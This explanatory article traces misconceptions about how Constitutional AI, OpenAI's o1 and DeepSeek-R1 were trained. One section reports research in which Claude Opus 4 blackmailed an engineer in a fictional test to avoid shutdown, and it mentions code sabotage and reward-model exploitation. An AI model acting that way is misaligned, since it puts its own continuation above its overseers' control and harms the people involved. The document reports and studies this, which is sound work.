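Bai and colleagues wrote that their method "partially replaces" RLHF, and they called the reward model a "hybrid" of human and AI judgement. In a footnote, they explain that they could have mixed human and AI labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, but left human labels out of the harmlessness data to show that the technique worked. They therefore divided the labels this way partly for the sake of the experiment, and a company training a product would not need to do the same.

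But the abstract is easy to misread because it describes a list of principles as the "only human oversight". The sentence before it is about identifying harmful outputs, so in context the claim applies only to harmlessness. When the phrase is quoted alone, it seems to describe the whole of training.

The results also made AI feedback look like a better replacement for human feedback than the experiment could establish. At a given level of helpfulness, crowdworkers found the new model less harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and it was almost never evasive. But when Anthropic collected the human harmlessness labels, it simply asked workers which response was less harmful, which favoured evasion. For the final test, it told workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. Some of the new model's advantage may therefore have come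 from better instructions rather than from AI judges. With too much training on AI feedback, the model also became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

### How the stronger claim spread

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published on 9 May 2023, sets out the principles the company was using for its first Claude model. Its description of the reinforcement learning phase includes the words "rather than using human feedback". The rest of that sentence limits this to choosing "the more harmless output", and an endnote describes the work as an extension of RLHF. But the introduction contrasts the constitution with "large-scale human feedback" without limiting the contrast to harmlessness.

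Press reports differed on whether they limited the claim to safety or harmlessness. In the Ars Technica article *AI gains "values" with Anthropic's new Constitutional AI chatbot approach*, Edwards (2023) described the method as working "without relying on human feedback to rate responses". The Decoder, a German AI news site, reported more precisely that the model received no human data on safety or harmlessness.

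The stronger version was still common three years later. When Anthropic released a new constitution in January 2026, *Anthropic overhauls Claude's Constitution with new safety ethics principles* (Çıtak, 2026) said that the company trains Claude on "ethical principles rather than human feedback". In May, a tutorial from the data-education organisation TDWI (2026) contrasted Constitutional AI with "inferring values from human preference ratings". Both descriptions exclude the human comparisons of helpfulness.

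An undated article by the vendor CBTW, which mentions models from mid-2025, makes the more specific claim that Claude 4 "has shifted" to RLAIF "to scale preference learning without human annotation". CBTW cites no source and presents AI feedback as new in Claude 4, although Anthropic had described using it for the first Claude two years earlier. The article is unreliable on other methods too. For example, it expands GRPO as "Guided Reward Propagation Optimization" instead of "Group Relative Policy Optimization".

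Other accounts assume that a method from a research paper must be how every later product was trained. An undated tutorial, GenAI Systems Lab's *Constitutional AI*, calls the 2022 method "the alignment technique behind every Claude model". This is partly right, since Anthropic did name Constitutional AI as a method it used for several generations of Claude, but "the" implies that it was the only one.

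### What Anthropic has disclosed about Claude

Anthropic's own documents sometimes encouraged this mistake. The *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024) says in its introduction that Anthropic used "various training methods, such as unsupervised learning and Constitutional AI". Unsupervised learning here means pretraining, so Constitutional AI is the only post-training method named. "Such as" shows that the list is incomplete, but a hurried reader could easily take it as complete.

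In 2024 Anthropic also described character training, which it called a variant of Constitutional AI. Claude writes messages related to a trait Anthropic wants it to have, such as questions about its values. It then produces several responses to each message and ranks them by how well they fit the trait. Anthropic trains a reward model on the rankings. Anthropic wrote that this teaches the traits without human feedback. That claim is true of the comparisons at this stage, but it doesn't describe the rest of Claude's training.

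The most useful record is the Transparency Hub, where Anthropic (2026) summarises how it trained each recent model. The entries show how the wording changed:

| Model | Post-training methods that Anthropic names | Data from contractors listed? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | Human feedback; Constitutional AI | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | Human feedback; Constitutional AI; character traits | Yes |
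| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 (September to November 2025) | Reinforcement learning from human feedback and from AI feedback | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Human feedback; AI feedback; character traits | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) | AI feedback; character traits | Yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | "Substantial post-training and fine-tuning" | No |
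| Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) to Haiku 5.5 (October 2026) | "Substantial post-training" | No |

The Claude 4 entry contradicts the belief that Constitutional AI replaced human feedback, since Anthropic lists human feedback first among its techniques for that model. The Sonnet 4.6 entry is the best support for the belief, because Anthropic describes "a variety of techniques including reinforcement from AI feedback" and the training of character traits there, but doesn't mention human feedback.

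This is weak evidence that Anthropic stopped using human feedback. The word "including" leaves room for other methods, and Anthropic named human feedback for Opus 4.6, which came out the same month. It may have trained the two models differently, or someone may have shortened a sentence. The Sonnet 4.6 entry also lists "data-labeling services and paid contractors" among its data sources, wording that Stanford CRFM also quotes from the Claude 4 system card. This shows that people still produced some of the training data, but not that they supplied preferences, because contractors can also write prompts or example answers.

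From April 2026 onwards, the entries are too vague to support either side. For Sonnet 5.5, released in September, Anthropic says only that the model "underwent substantial post-training" to become an effective assistant whose behaviour fits the constitution. Anthropic stopped mentioning human feedback and AI feedback at the same time, so it more likely changed how it writes its summaries than abandoned both methods.

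### What "Teaching Claude why" revealed about Claude 4

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about Claude 4 by examining why it misbehaved. In 2025 Anthropic had reported that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of trials.

They considered three possibilities. Anthropic's training for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour might have rewarded such actions by accident. Training for other abilities, such as coding, might have produced them as a side effect. Or the safety training might not have covered situations like this, in which case Claude would fall back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AIs.

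Kutasov and colleagues concluded that a gap in safety training was largely responsible for Claude 4's behavior in the blackmail scenario, where the model used software tools to act on its own. They wrote that "the vast majority" of Claude 4's alignment data was "standard chat-based RLHF data". None of that data showed the model using tools in this way.

That statement is hard to reconcile with the idea that Claude 4 had moved to training "without human annotation". However, it covers only the alignment data and not, for example, training on maths or code. "RLHF" may also be shorthand for any training against Anthropic's reward model, which since 2022 could have been trained partly on AI comparisons. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version of the study, spells the term out as "Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback", but doesn't give the share of comparisons that came from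 people. The study and the Claude 4 entry together show that human feedback was still part of the process, but not how large a part.

Several experiments supported the team's explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a test scenario when the AI was not named Claude, which suggests that its safety training was tied to the Claude character. When the team ran a smaller version of the alignment training on a smaller model, the misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off, though it should have risen if the training had been rewarding it. Training a base model on stories about well-behaved AIs before otherwise identical fine-tuning also reduced the misbehaviour.

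To fill the gap, the team then tried the obvious approach of showing Claude examples of an AI resisting similar temptations. About 10,000 of these only reduced Sonnet 4's misbehaviour rate from 22% to 15%. When the responses also included reasoning about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

A much smaller dataset did equally well. In its conversations, the user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, so the examples differ considerably from the test, in which the AI itself must choose. Claude drafted each response and then rewrote it using the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. The rewriting step closely resembles the revisions of 2022, except that it uses a detailed document instead of one-sentence principles.

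Anthropic also trained models on AI-written documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs. The models learned from this text as they do in pretraining, and in one experiment this training reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The team also made the reinforcement learning tasks more varied by adding descriptions of tools the model didn't need, which produced a small but significant further improvement.

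Anthropic has used these techniques in every production model since Opus 4.5. It trained the slightly earlier Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios that resembled the test. That model almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Opus 4.5 did. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on smaller models and warned that the new methods "are not a replacement for good RL training". *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four more kinds of failure in frontier models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

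### How the meaning of "constitution" changed

In the 2022 paper, the constitution was a set of short instructions and a few worked examples. The researchers chose the principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way and put them into prompts for the model that wrote critiques or compared responses. Under a typical principle, the model picked the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. By May 2023 the list had grown to nearly 60 principles, which the model still used one at a time. Their sources included the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service.

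Outsiders first saw the next version of Claude's constitution by accident in late 2025, when Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its own values, which he called the "soul document". Amanda Askell of Anthropic soon confirmed that the company had used the document in training (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*). Her confirmation didn't reveal what else went into Opus 4.5's training.

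Anthropic published the full constitution on 21 January 2026. It is over 35,000 tokens long and written mainly for Claude. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, explain their reasons at length because they expect good judgement to generalise better than unexplained rules. They use "constitution" to mean what "constitutes" Claude, as in a person's fundamental nature, not a fixed set of rules to apply mechanically. They treat the document as the final authority on how Claude should behave, which all other training should follow.

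The document also has a broader role in training. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that Claude uses the constitution to generate several kinds of training data: material that teaches the constitution, conversations where it might matter, responses that fit its values, and rankings of possible responses. Only the last two have close counterparts in the 2022 method.

Because the old name survived, people use the 2022 paper to explain the 2026 document. In *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, Nolan (2026) described the new constitution in terms of the original critique-and-revision procedure, although Anthropic said in its announcement that its approach had "evolved significantly". Nolan avoided the larger mistake of saying that the method replaced human feedback, and wrote that it doesn't rely "solely" on that feedback.

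The announcement also says that the constitution now "plays an even more central role in training", but this doesn't imply that human feedback matters less than before. A constitution sets the standard for judging a response, and either a person or an AI model can apply it. For example, Anthropic could give human annotators the same document and ask them which of two responses fits it better.

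## The belief that OpenAI's o1 relied on tree search and process rewards

OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. It said it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning but did not publish the algorithm or explain where the reward came from. Many outsiders concluded that o1 explored a tree of possible reasoning steps while a reward model graded each one, and several research groups designed similar systems.

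The belief combines claims that need separate evidence. A developer can run a tree search during training, to find good solutions for the model to learn from, or when the model answers a user. A process reward model, which scores each step of a solution and not only the final answer, can also be used at either stage. OpenAI could have used either method in training even if the finished o1 just writes one long chain of thought.

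### Three methods applied to one maths problem

*Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, a set of lecture slides by Rush and Ritter from late 2024, uses a problem in which three baskets each hold 9 apples, 15 oranges and 14 bananas, and a fourth holds two fewer of each fruit. A correct solution finds 38 pieces of fruit in each of the first three baskets, 114 in those three together, 32 in the fourth, and 146 in all. A model might get the first two steps right but then subtract 2 instead of 6 from 38, which would put 36 pieces in the fourth basket and give an answer of 150.

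Reinforcement learning on final answers is the simplest method. A program compares the model's answer, 150, with the correct answer, 146, and gives the whole solution a reward of zero, so the two correct steps become less likely along with the wrong one. The model can still learn which steps are good, because over many attempts correct steps lead to 146 more often than wrong ones do.

A process reward model would give high scores to the first two steps and a low score to the third, which shows the model being trained where it went wrong. The developer can get these scores by having people label each step, or by having the model finish the solution many times from each step and counting how often it reaches 146.

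Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) builds a tree with the problem at the root and a possible reasoning step at every other node. It repeats four stages:

1. Selection: starting from the problem, the algorithm follows the most promising steps to the edge of the tree, here perhaps the step that gives 114.
2. Expansion: the model writes several possible next steps, such as "38 − 6 = 32" and "38 − 2 = 36", and the algorithm picks one.
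3. Rollout: the model finishes the solution from there, and a program checks the answer.
4. Backpropagation: the algorithm adds the result to the record of every step on the path.

During selection, the algorithm picks the step with the highest value of:

w / N + α √( ln N_parent / N )

N is the number of times the search has visited a step, w is how many of those visits ended in a correct answer, and N_parent is the number of visits to the step before it. The first term is higher for steps that have worked, and the second is higher for steps that the search has rarely tried. Suppose α is 1 and the search has made ten visits to the step before the fourth basket. Eight went on to the correct subtraction, and four of those eight reached 146. The other two visits went on to the wrong subtraction and failed. The correct step scores about 1.04 and the wrong one about 1.07, so the search tries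 the wrong step again. If that fails too, the wrong step's score drops to about 0.89 and the search returns to the correct one.

### From Q* to the launch of o1

The belief is older than o1. In November 2023, during a leadership crisis at OpenAI, a leak described a new model that could solve certain maths problems given vast computing resources. The work was called Q*, and later rumours called a successor "Strawberry". The leak described a result, but people soon guessed at methods, including self-play and tree search.

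OpenAI had also published research on step-level rewards in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). In that research, according to *Scaling of Search and Learning* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), when a model writes many solutions and a reward model picks the best, accuracy eventually stops improving if the reward model scores only outcomes, but scoring each step avoids this plateau. The finding made process rewards a reasonable guess for o1. However, it concerns choosing among finished solutions, so it doesn't show that OpenAI later used step scores to train a model.

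OpenAI's staff had also shown an interest in search. Noam Brown, who had built a superhuman poker program before he joined the company, was leading work on search there. Rush and Ritter's slides quote him as wishing he had realised sooner how much scaling up search would help in poker.

When OpenAI launched o1, it wrote that its algorithm teaches the model "how to think productively using its chain of thought", and that performance improves with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking. It also published two plots of o1's accuracy on AIME, an American maths competition. In one, accuracy rose with the amount of computing used in training, and in the other with the amount used at test time, when the model answers. A developer chooses how much computing to use in training, so people who saw both plots could easily assume that OpenAI also had a setting for test-time compute.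 Tree search has such a setting, since it can explore more or fewer branches.

### Lambert's first reading

Nathan Lambert accepted the search theory at first. In Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1*, published in September 2024, he wrote that he thought OpenAI had trained o1 with process rewards combined with a check of the final answer. He guessed that when o1 answered a user, it wrote several candidates for each reasoning step, rated them and continued from the best, which would be a search only one step deep.

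Lambert relied on three clues. The first was the plot, because he thought a model could not achieve the results in it just by generating more tokens in the ordinary way. The second was the price. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for o1-preview, the first version it released. The input price matched that of Claude 3 Opus at launch, yet Lambert believed that o1 was no larger than GPT-4o, so he inferred that the extra computing went into candidates that users never saw. The third clue was the sample reasoning OpenAI had published, in which o1 interrupted its reasoning with phrases like "Wait, is that right". He thought this would be "quite odd" for a model that just wrote one token after another, because such models tended to stick to their mistakes.

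None of the clues was decisive. A price reflects what customers will pay as well as what the computing costs. Lambert himself pointed out that the samples rambled forwards and that real backtracking would be harder to serve to millions of users. He also reported that an OpenAI representative had told developers that o1 was a "model" and "not a system". Lambert suspected that this wasn't the whole story, and fitted it to his theory by proposing that one model both wrote the steps and graded them.

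He warned that "Not all of this is a sure thing", but he also wrote that o1 was "definitely" trained with a search algorithm based on reinforcement learning, and called it the first large-scale product that searches over text. Someone skimming the post would more likely remember those claims than the warning.

### Rush and Ritter's four hypotheses

Sasha Rush and Daniel Ritter were more systematic. They drew on published research, conversations with experts (Lambert among them) and rumours from social media, and were open about using all three. They assumed that the finished o1 was a single model with a coherent chain of thought, and asked how OpenAI might have trained it. They considered four "suspects":

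| Hypothesis | How training would work | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and check | Sample many chains of thought and train on those that reach a correct answer | Very simple; good results in earlier research | No evidence that it teaches correction or planning; wastes computing |
| Process rewards | Use step scores to guide the model to better chains, then train on the successful ones | Guidance during reasoning works | May not be enough for planning; writing and grading must fit into one chain |
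| Search, as in AlphaZero | Explore solutions with a guided search, then train the model and the guide on the results | A famous success in games; can use more computing in training | Expensive and complex; "OpenAI comments / rumors" |
| Learning to correct | Start from a failed chain, search for a correction that works, and train on the whole sequence | Teaches correction; needs only one model to answer | Complex training; little evidence so far |

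AlphaZero is the DeepMind program that mastered chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself with MCTS.

The last hypothesis weakens any argument about tree search that relies on o1's visible reasoning. A developer can search a tree, write out the path, including its wrong turns, as one continuous text, and train a model to imitate it. The model would then backtrack within a single chain, and nobody could tell from its output whether it had learned to do so from tree search.

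### Lambert's reversal

Rush's lecture helped change Lambert's mind. In early December 2024, in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, Lambert argued that OpenAI could have built o1 without test-time search or process rewards. The model would write one long chain of thought, and the reward would come mainly from things a computer can check, such as maths answers and unit tests. He wrote that reinforcement learning is a kind of search that doesn't need a tree, since the model tries different things and keeps what earns a reward.

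Lambert had to explain how OpenAI could have produced its test-time plot without search. Suppose OpenAI samples many responses to each test problem, and their lengths vary by chance. It could group the responses by number of tokens and plot each group's accuracy against its length. If longer responses are more often correct, the line rises, even though nobody controlled how long the model thought. Each group needs enough responses to every problem, because hard problems tend to draw longer responses and would otherwise distort the comparison. Lambert showed that a plot like OpenAI's is possible without search, but he had no evidence that OpenAI had made it this way.

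He had also since noticed in his own work that when AI2 continued Tülu 3's reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for longer than was useful, the model began to write things like "wait, let me check that" several times in one response. He had thought this behaviour would be odd without search, but it had appeared in a model trained only on outcomes.

Lambert's second account also goes beyond what OpenAI disclosed. He wrote, without giving a source, that OpenAI uses "extensive LLM-as-a-judge feedback" to find where a chain of thought goes wrong and to suggest a better next step. In a footnote he allowed that OpenAI might have used process rewards to create early training examples, though he didn't expect the company to have used them at scale. He had changed his mind mostly about search, since he still thought feedback on some intermediate steps, though not all, was likely.

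He blamed OpenAI for the confusion, saying it communicated the launch "to make people think that it actively used some sort of search". He pointed to the paired plots, the talk of self-play and Brown's search team. The plots could mislead, but all this is thin evidence of a deliberate plan. An OpenAI representative also told developers that o1 was "not a system", which the company would have been unlikely to allow if it wanted people to believe in a hidden search system.

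A reader made much the same point under the post. They had also tried to take OpenAI at its word in September, but reached the opposite conclusion from Lambert's. The reader inferred a single chain of thought because OpenAI had called o1 a model and each published sample was plainly one continuous line of text. They reasoned that if o1 was choosing between hidden branches, OpenAI was deliberately obscuring it. Lambert's early posts then persuaded them that a hidden search was quite possible. The reader also suggested that OpenAI might have searched during training and turned the results into single chains for the model to imitate, which is close to Rush and Ritter's fourth hypothesis.

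### What OpenAI's staff said about o1

OpenAI's staff made several relevant remarks in 2024, which outsiders know mostly through other people's quotations. Besides the "not a system" comment, Lambert reported in September that leaders of the o1 project had described o1 as one model, and that OpenAI hoped to give users more control over how long it thinks.

Rush and Ritter's slides quote an OpenAI video about how the team came to its approach. The speaker says the obvious idea was to have people write out their thinking and train on that. The team then found that reinforcement learning on the model's own chains of thought could "do even better", which the speaker called the "Aha!" moment. Brown has also said that while the team was discussing how to get o1 to do things like correct itself, the model learned to do them on its own.

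Together these remarks are good evidence that the finished o1 is one model writing one chain of thought, since they come from people close to the project and agree with the published samples. They are much weaker evidence about training, and none of them rules out step scores or tree search at that stage. Brown's remark counts against the idea that OpenAI deliberately built examples of self-correction, but a model could learn to correct itself without such examples while a process reward model graded its steps.

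### What outsiders built on the belief

*O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) began within weeks of o1's launch. The team studied the eight samples of reasoning that OpenAI had published, counted words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and asked two doctoral students in mathematics to reconstruct how o1 had thought through a problem. To the team, o1's reasoning looked like a tree search in which it turned back at bad nodes, so they set out to build such trees and turn them into training data.

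They used a 7-billion-parameter maths model to propose steps. With three options per step and ten steps, the last level of a full tree would contain 3¹⁰, or 59,049, steps, so they kept only the best few branches at each level. To grade the steps, they first tried Math-Shepherd, an open process reward model, but it performed poorly on hard problems and they switched to OpenAI's own o1-mini. They then traced a path through each tree that included some wrong turns and backtracking, and used GPT-4o to make the text flow.

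This gave them 327 examples of what they called "journey learning". For comparison, they trained the same models on 327 examples that showed only the correct path through the same trees. On a 500-problem maths test, one model scored 47.0% with journey learning and 38.6% with only correct paths, and another scored 42.8% and 34.8% respectively. A further round of DPO added 0.2 points to the first model's score and 1.2 to the second's.

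The experiment supports training on mistakes and their corrections, though some of the gain may come from GPT-4o's rewriting or from the longer text. It can't show that OpenAI trained o1 this way. Qin and colleagues acknowledged that they lacked "sufficient empirical evidence" for their hypotheses about how o1's long thoughts work, yet in the paper's abstract they called journey learning "the most crucial component of O1 technology that we have successfully decoded".

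In November the team used a much simpler method, described in the second part of *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024). They prompted o1 to write long solutions and fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter Qwen maths model on tens of thousands of them. The fine-tuned model solved 13 of 30 AIME problems, against 12 for o1-preview and 21 for o1-mini. A one-problem lead means little, but the model roughly matched o1-preview through plain supervised fine-tuning on another model's output.

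Huang and colleagues still described tree search as one of the most effective ways to produce long reasoning, but found it slow and expensive. They were uneasy about their own success. They wrote that other groups were using the same shortcut without admitting it, which made it hard to tell who had worked out how to train a reasoning model. A student model trained this way also can't be expected to go far beyond its teacher.

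Zeng and colleagues' "roadmap" for reproducing o1, from December 2024, is a survey organised around a theory of how o1 works. They believed that o1 depended heavily on search, both during training and when answering users. They thought OpenAI was more likely to have used a process reward model for maths and code than one that scores only outcomes. One of their clues was that customers could fine-tune o1 with a few examples. They inferred from this that OpenAI had a reward model trained on many subjects, but a product feature is weak evidence of how OpenAI originally trained the model.

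Zeng and colleagues' detailed predictions are more careful than the slogan. During training, they expected a tree search or plain rejection sampling, since a computer can check the results and nobody is waiting for an answer. At test time, they thought o1 more likely revised its own work in sequence, as it seems to in the published samples. Searching a large tree would take a lot of compute at that stage, and searching hard for responses that a reward model scores highly can lead to worse answers. They therefore agreed with Lambert's December view that the finished o1 doesn't search a tree, but they used "search" broadly enough to include a model rereading and correcting its own work, which almost any reasoning model does.

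Besta, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Language Models*, turned the theory into a general design. In the first version of their "blueprint", from January 2025, they wrote that the design of reasoning models "likely integrates" elements such as MCTS or beam search, reinforcement learning and process-based supervision, and credited this to unspecified "emerging analyses". In their framework, the user's question starts a reasoning structure, usually a tree, in which one model proposes steps and another estimates their value. They built x1, a software framework for trying out such designs, and recommended training the two models in several phases.

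The blueprint did allow for models whose reasoning happens entirely inside one network, and put Alibaba's QwQ in that group. It listed o3, OpenAI's successor to o1, as "potentially" a model with an explicit MCTS. The blueprint can still help someone build a tree-search system, but it adds no evidence for the guesses about OpenAI's models that it started from.

### DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempts

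That same month, DeepSeek released R1 and explained how it had trained the model and what had failed. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also describes R1-Zero, an experimental model trained by reinforcement learning alone, with rewards for correct answers and the required format. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. During training, its responses grew longer, its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased at one point, and it began to check its work and try other approaches.

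R1 itself reached 79.8% on the same test, and DeepSeek gives o1's score as 79.2%. Matching o1 on a test like this therefore doesn't require tree search or process rewards. To address the possible objection that its base model had already been trained on o1's reasoning from the web, DeepSeek repeated the experiment with a small Qwen maths model released before o1. Reinforcement learning brought that model's score to 22.3% on the test, compared with 7.9% for Qwen's instruction-tuned version.

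DeepSeek had tried both of the methods that outsiders attributed to OpenAI. It gave three reasons for giving up on process reward models:

- It is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether a step is correct. Models may label steps badly, and people can't label enough of them.
- The model being trained learns to exploit the reward model, and retraining the reward model takes more computing and complicates the process.

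DeepSeek found that process reward models were good at ranking finished responses and guiding a search, but in large-scale reinforcement learning their benefit was small compared with the extra computation they required.

To try MCTS, DeepSeek had its model mark off its reasoning steps. A value model, which estimates how promising a partial solution is, then guided the search for answers. DeepSeek trained both models on the results and repeated the process, much as AlphaZero had done for games. But a language model can continue a text in far more ways than a chess player can move, so DeepSeek capped the number of branches, which sometimes trapped the search among mediocre solutions. The value model was also hard to train, and since it guided every step, its errors limited how much the main model could improve.

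### Reasons that a textbook added

Later explanations of why DeepSeek chose not to use a process reward model for R1 don't always match the reasons DeepSeek gave. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, lists four reasons in its answer to a review question. DeepSeek did report one of them, that a model can learn to write steps that only look correct.

The other three are the textbook's own or come from elsewhere in DeepSeek's account. One is that maths and code have answers a program can check, so no step scores are needed. DeepSeek relied on such checks but didn't list them among its reasons for abandoning process rewards. Another is that GRPO, DeepSeek's algorithm, compares several responses to the same prompt and so already shows which strategies work. This explains how a model can learn without step scores, but it doesn't make them redundant. *DeepSeek-R1* cites the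 paper that introduced GRPO among those that investigated process rewards.

The textbook's last claim is that grading every step would have stopped the model from learning to correct itself. It presents this as fact, but DeepSeek's discussion of process reward models contains no such finding. DeepSeek did give a similar reason for a different decision, skipping SFT for R1-Zero. It suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model explored.

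The answer also leaves out the first two problems on DeepSeek's list, which are that steps are hard to define and hard to judge. It describes R1's rewards as accuracy and format only, which is true of R1-Zero, but R1's later training also used reward models for helpfulness and safety.

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how research projects developed, covers the same episode and gives only the reasons DeepSeek recorded. The textbook's four reasons are mostly plausible as theory, but a student would wrongly conclude that DeepSeek gave all four.

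### Why DeepSeek's failure doesn't settle the question

The claim that R1 proves OpenAI used only final-answer rewards for o1 is also unsupported, since two companies can reach similar scores by different methods. DeepSeek's experiments show what worked for DeepSeek, in what it calls the early stages of developing R1. OpenAI had been studying step-level rewards since at least 2023 and had released a large set of human-labelled steps, so it may have had better process reward models than DeepSeek.

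DeepSeek cautioned that its failures do "not imply that these approaches are incapable of developing effective reasoning models". It also suggested that MCTS or majority voting could complement R1's long chains of thought. Majority voting, which takes the most common answer from many attempts, raised R1's AIME score from 79.8% to 86.7%.

Others have since had more success with tree search in training. *DeepSearch* (2025) builds MCTS into reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, presents this as a way past a bottleneck in such training, and reports gains. Each node is a step in a solution and has its own estimated value, and the model can learn from correct, incorrect and unfinished paths. The algorithm chooses where to continue by comparing unexplored nodes across the whole tree, whereas standard MCTS starts at the root and works down one branch at a time. An early choice is therefore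 less likely to confine the search to one region. This difference may matter because DeepSeek had trouble with searches that got stuck, although the two projects didn't test their methods under the same conditions.

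## DeepSeek-R1 and the claim that GRPO replaced RLHF

When DeepSeek published R1's training method in January 2025, outsiders who wanted to build a reasoning model could copy it instead of guessing how o1 worked. People soon reduced the method to the claim that GRPO, DeepSeek's reinforcement learning algorithm, had replaced RLHF.

The slogan treats an algorithm as the rival of a source of feedback. GRPO is a way of updating a model once its responses have scores, and the scores can come from anywhere. If they come from a reward model trained on human comparisons, the lab is still doing RLHF. What does away with human preferences is RLVR, in which a program checks the answer, and RLVR works with PPO too:

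| Training stage | Algorithm | Where the reward comes from |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, last stage | PPO | Reward model trained on human comparisons |
| Tülu 3, last stage | PPO | Programs that check answers |
| R1-Zero | GRPO | Programs that check answers and format |
| R1, last stage | GRPO | Programs for reasoning tasks; reward models for helpfulness and safety |

### How GRPO works

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each response's reward with the average for the group. The advantage of response i, which determines how strongly training favours or discourages it, is:

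A_i = ( r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G) ) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward, G is the number of responses, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. Suppose the model answers a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

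Rare results have the largest effect. If the model gets seven of the eight right, each correct answer gets +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a reasoning model of the same name, describes a way to avoid wasting computation on such groups. The team first generated 16 responses to a problem and dropped the problem if fewer than 5% or more than 80% were correct. Otherwise it generated a full group of 128 responses, and trained on the problem only if between 10% and 80% of those were correct.

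The update itself comes from PPO. For each response y_i to a prompt x, let ρ_i be the response's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. GRPO maximises the average over the group of:

min( ρ_i A_i , clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i ) − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

The clip function keeps ρ_i between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so making a good response more than 1 + ε times as likely in one round of updates doesn't increase the objective any further. DeepSeek set ε to 10 in R1's first reinforcement learning stage, a very loose limit. It found that a lower value discarded the learning signal from many tokens and a higher one could make training unstable. The last term is the familiar penalty for drifting from a reference model.

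GRPO drops PPO's value function, the network that estimates the expected score. That network is usually about as large as the policy, so removing it saves a lot of memory. It is also hard to train for reasoning, because it has to predict the final reward from a partial response, and a reasoning model may later correct a mistake and change its answer. GRPO instead uses the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt, which requires generating many responses to every prompt. When a program checks the answers, training doesn't need a reward model either, so only the policy and the reference model remain.

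DeepSeek also changed how the KL penalty works. In InstructGPT's version of PPO, the penalty reduces the reward at every token, so it adds up over a response and may discourage long ones. GRPO instead puts the penalty directly into the objective. DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the model could move much further from its starting point than with a fixed reference.

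### How much GRPO contributed to R1

DeepSeek had introduced GRPO in 2024 in work on maths, so the algorithm was not new when R1 came out. DeepSeek's own comparison of GRPO and PPO also suggests that PPO could have done a similar job. The comparison is in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025.

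DeepSeek trained a 16-billion-parameter coding model on maths problems with both PPO and GRPO. PPO's λ setting controls how far its advantages depend on the value function's intermediate predictions rather than on the final reward. With λ at 0.95, the default in most open-source versions, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO, but with λ at 1.0 it came close. DeepSeek concluded that GRPO was more practical because it needs less tuning and less memory. The experiment covered only one small model and one kind of task, but Xu and colleagues also found that PPO's results depended heavily on its settings when they compared it with DPO.

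DeepSeek's key findings for people who want to reproduce its work cover a strong base model, reliable ways of checking answers, and a combination of SFT and reinforcement learning, but not GRPO. Early in the project, DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, a maths competition, and their responses became repetitive as they grew longer. Models with 32 billion parameters or more did improve. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, since DeepSeek later got good results from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in maths.

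In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, also stressed that the base model has to be a decent guesser already, because a group of wrong guesses gives "no learning signal whatsoever".

### R1-Zero and R1

DeepSeek trained two models, R1-Zero and R1, and much of the confusion about R1 comes from mixing them up. R1-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning on the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without SFT first. Training ran for 10,400 steps, and at each step the model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions. The reward gave equal weight to getting the answer right and to putting the reasoning between the required tags. DeepSeek avoided reward models here because it had seen models learn to exploit them in long training runs.

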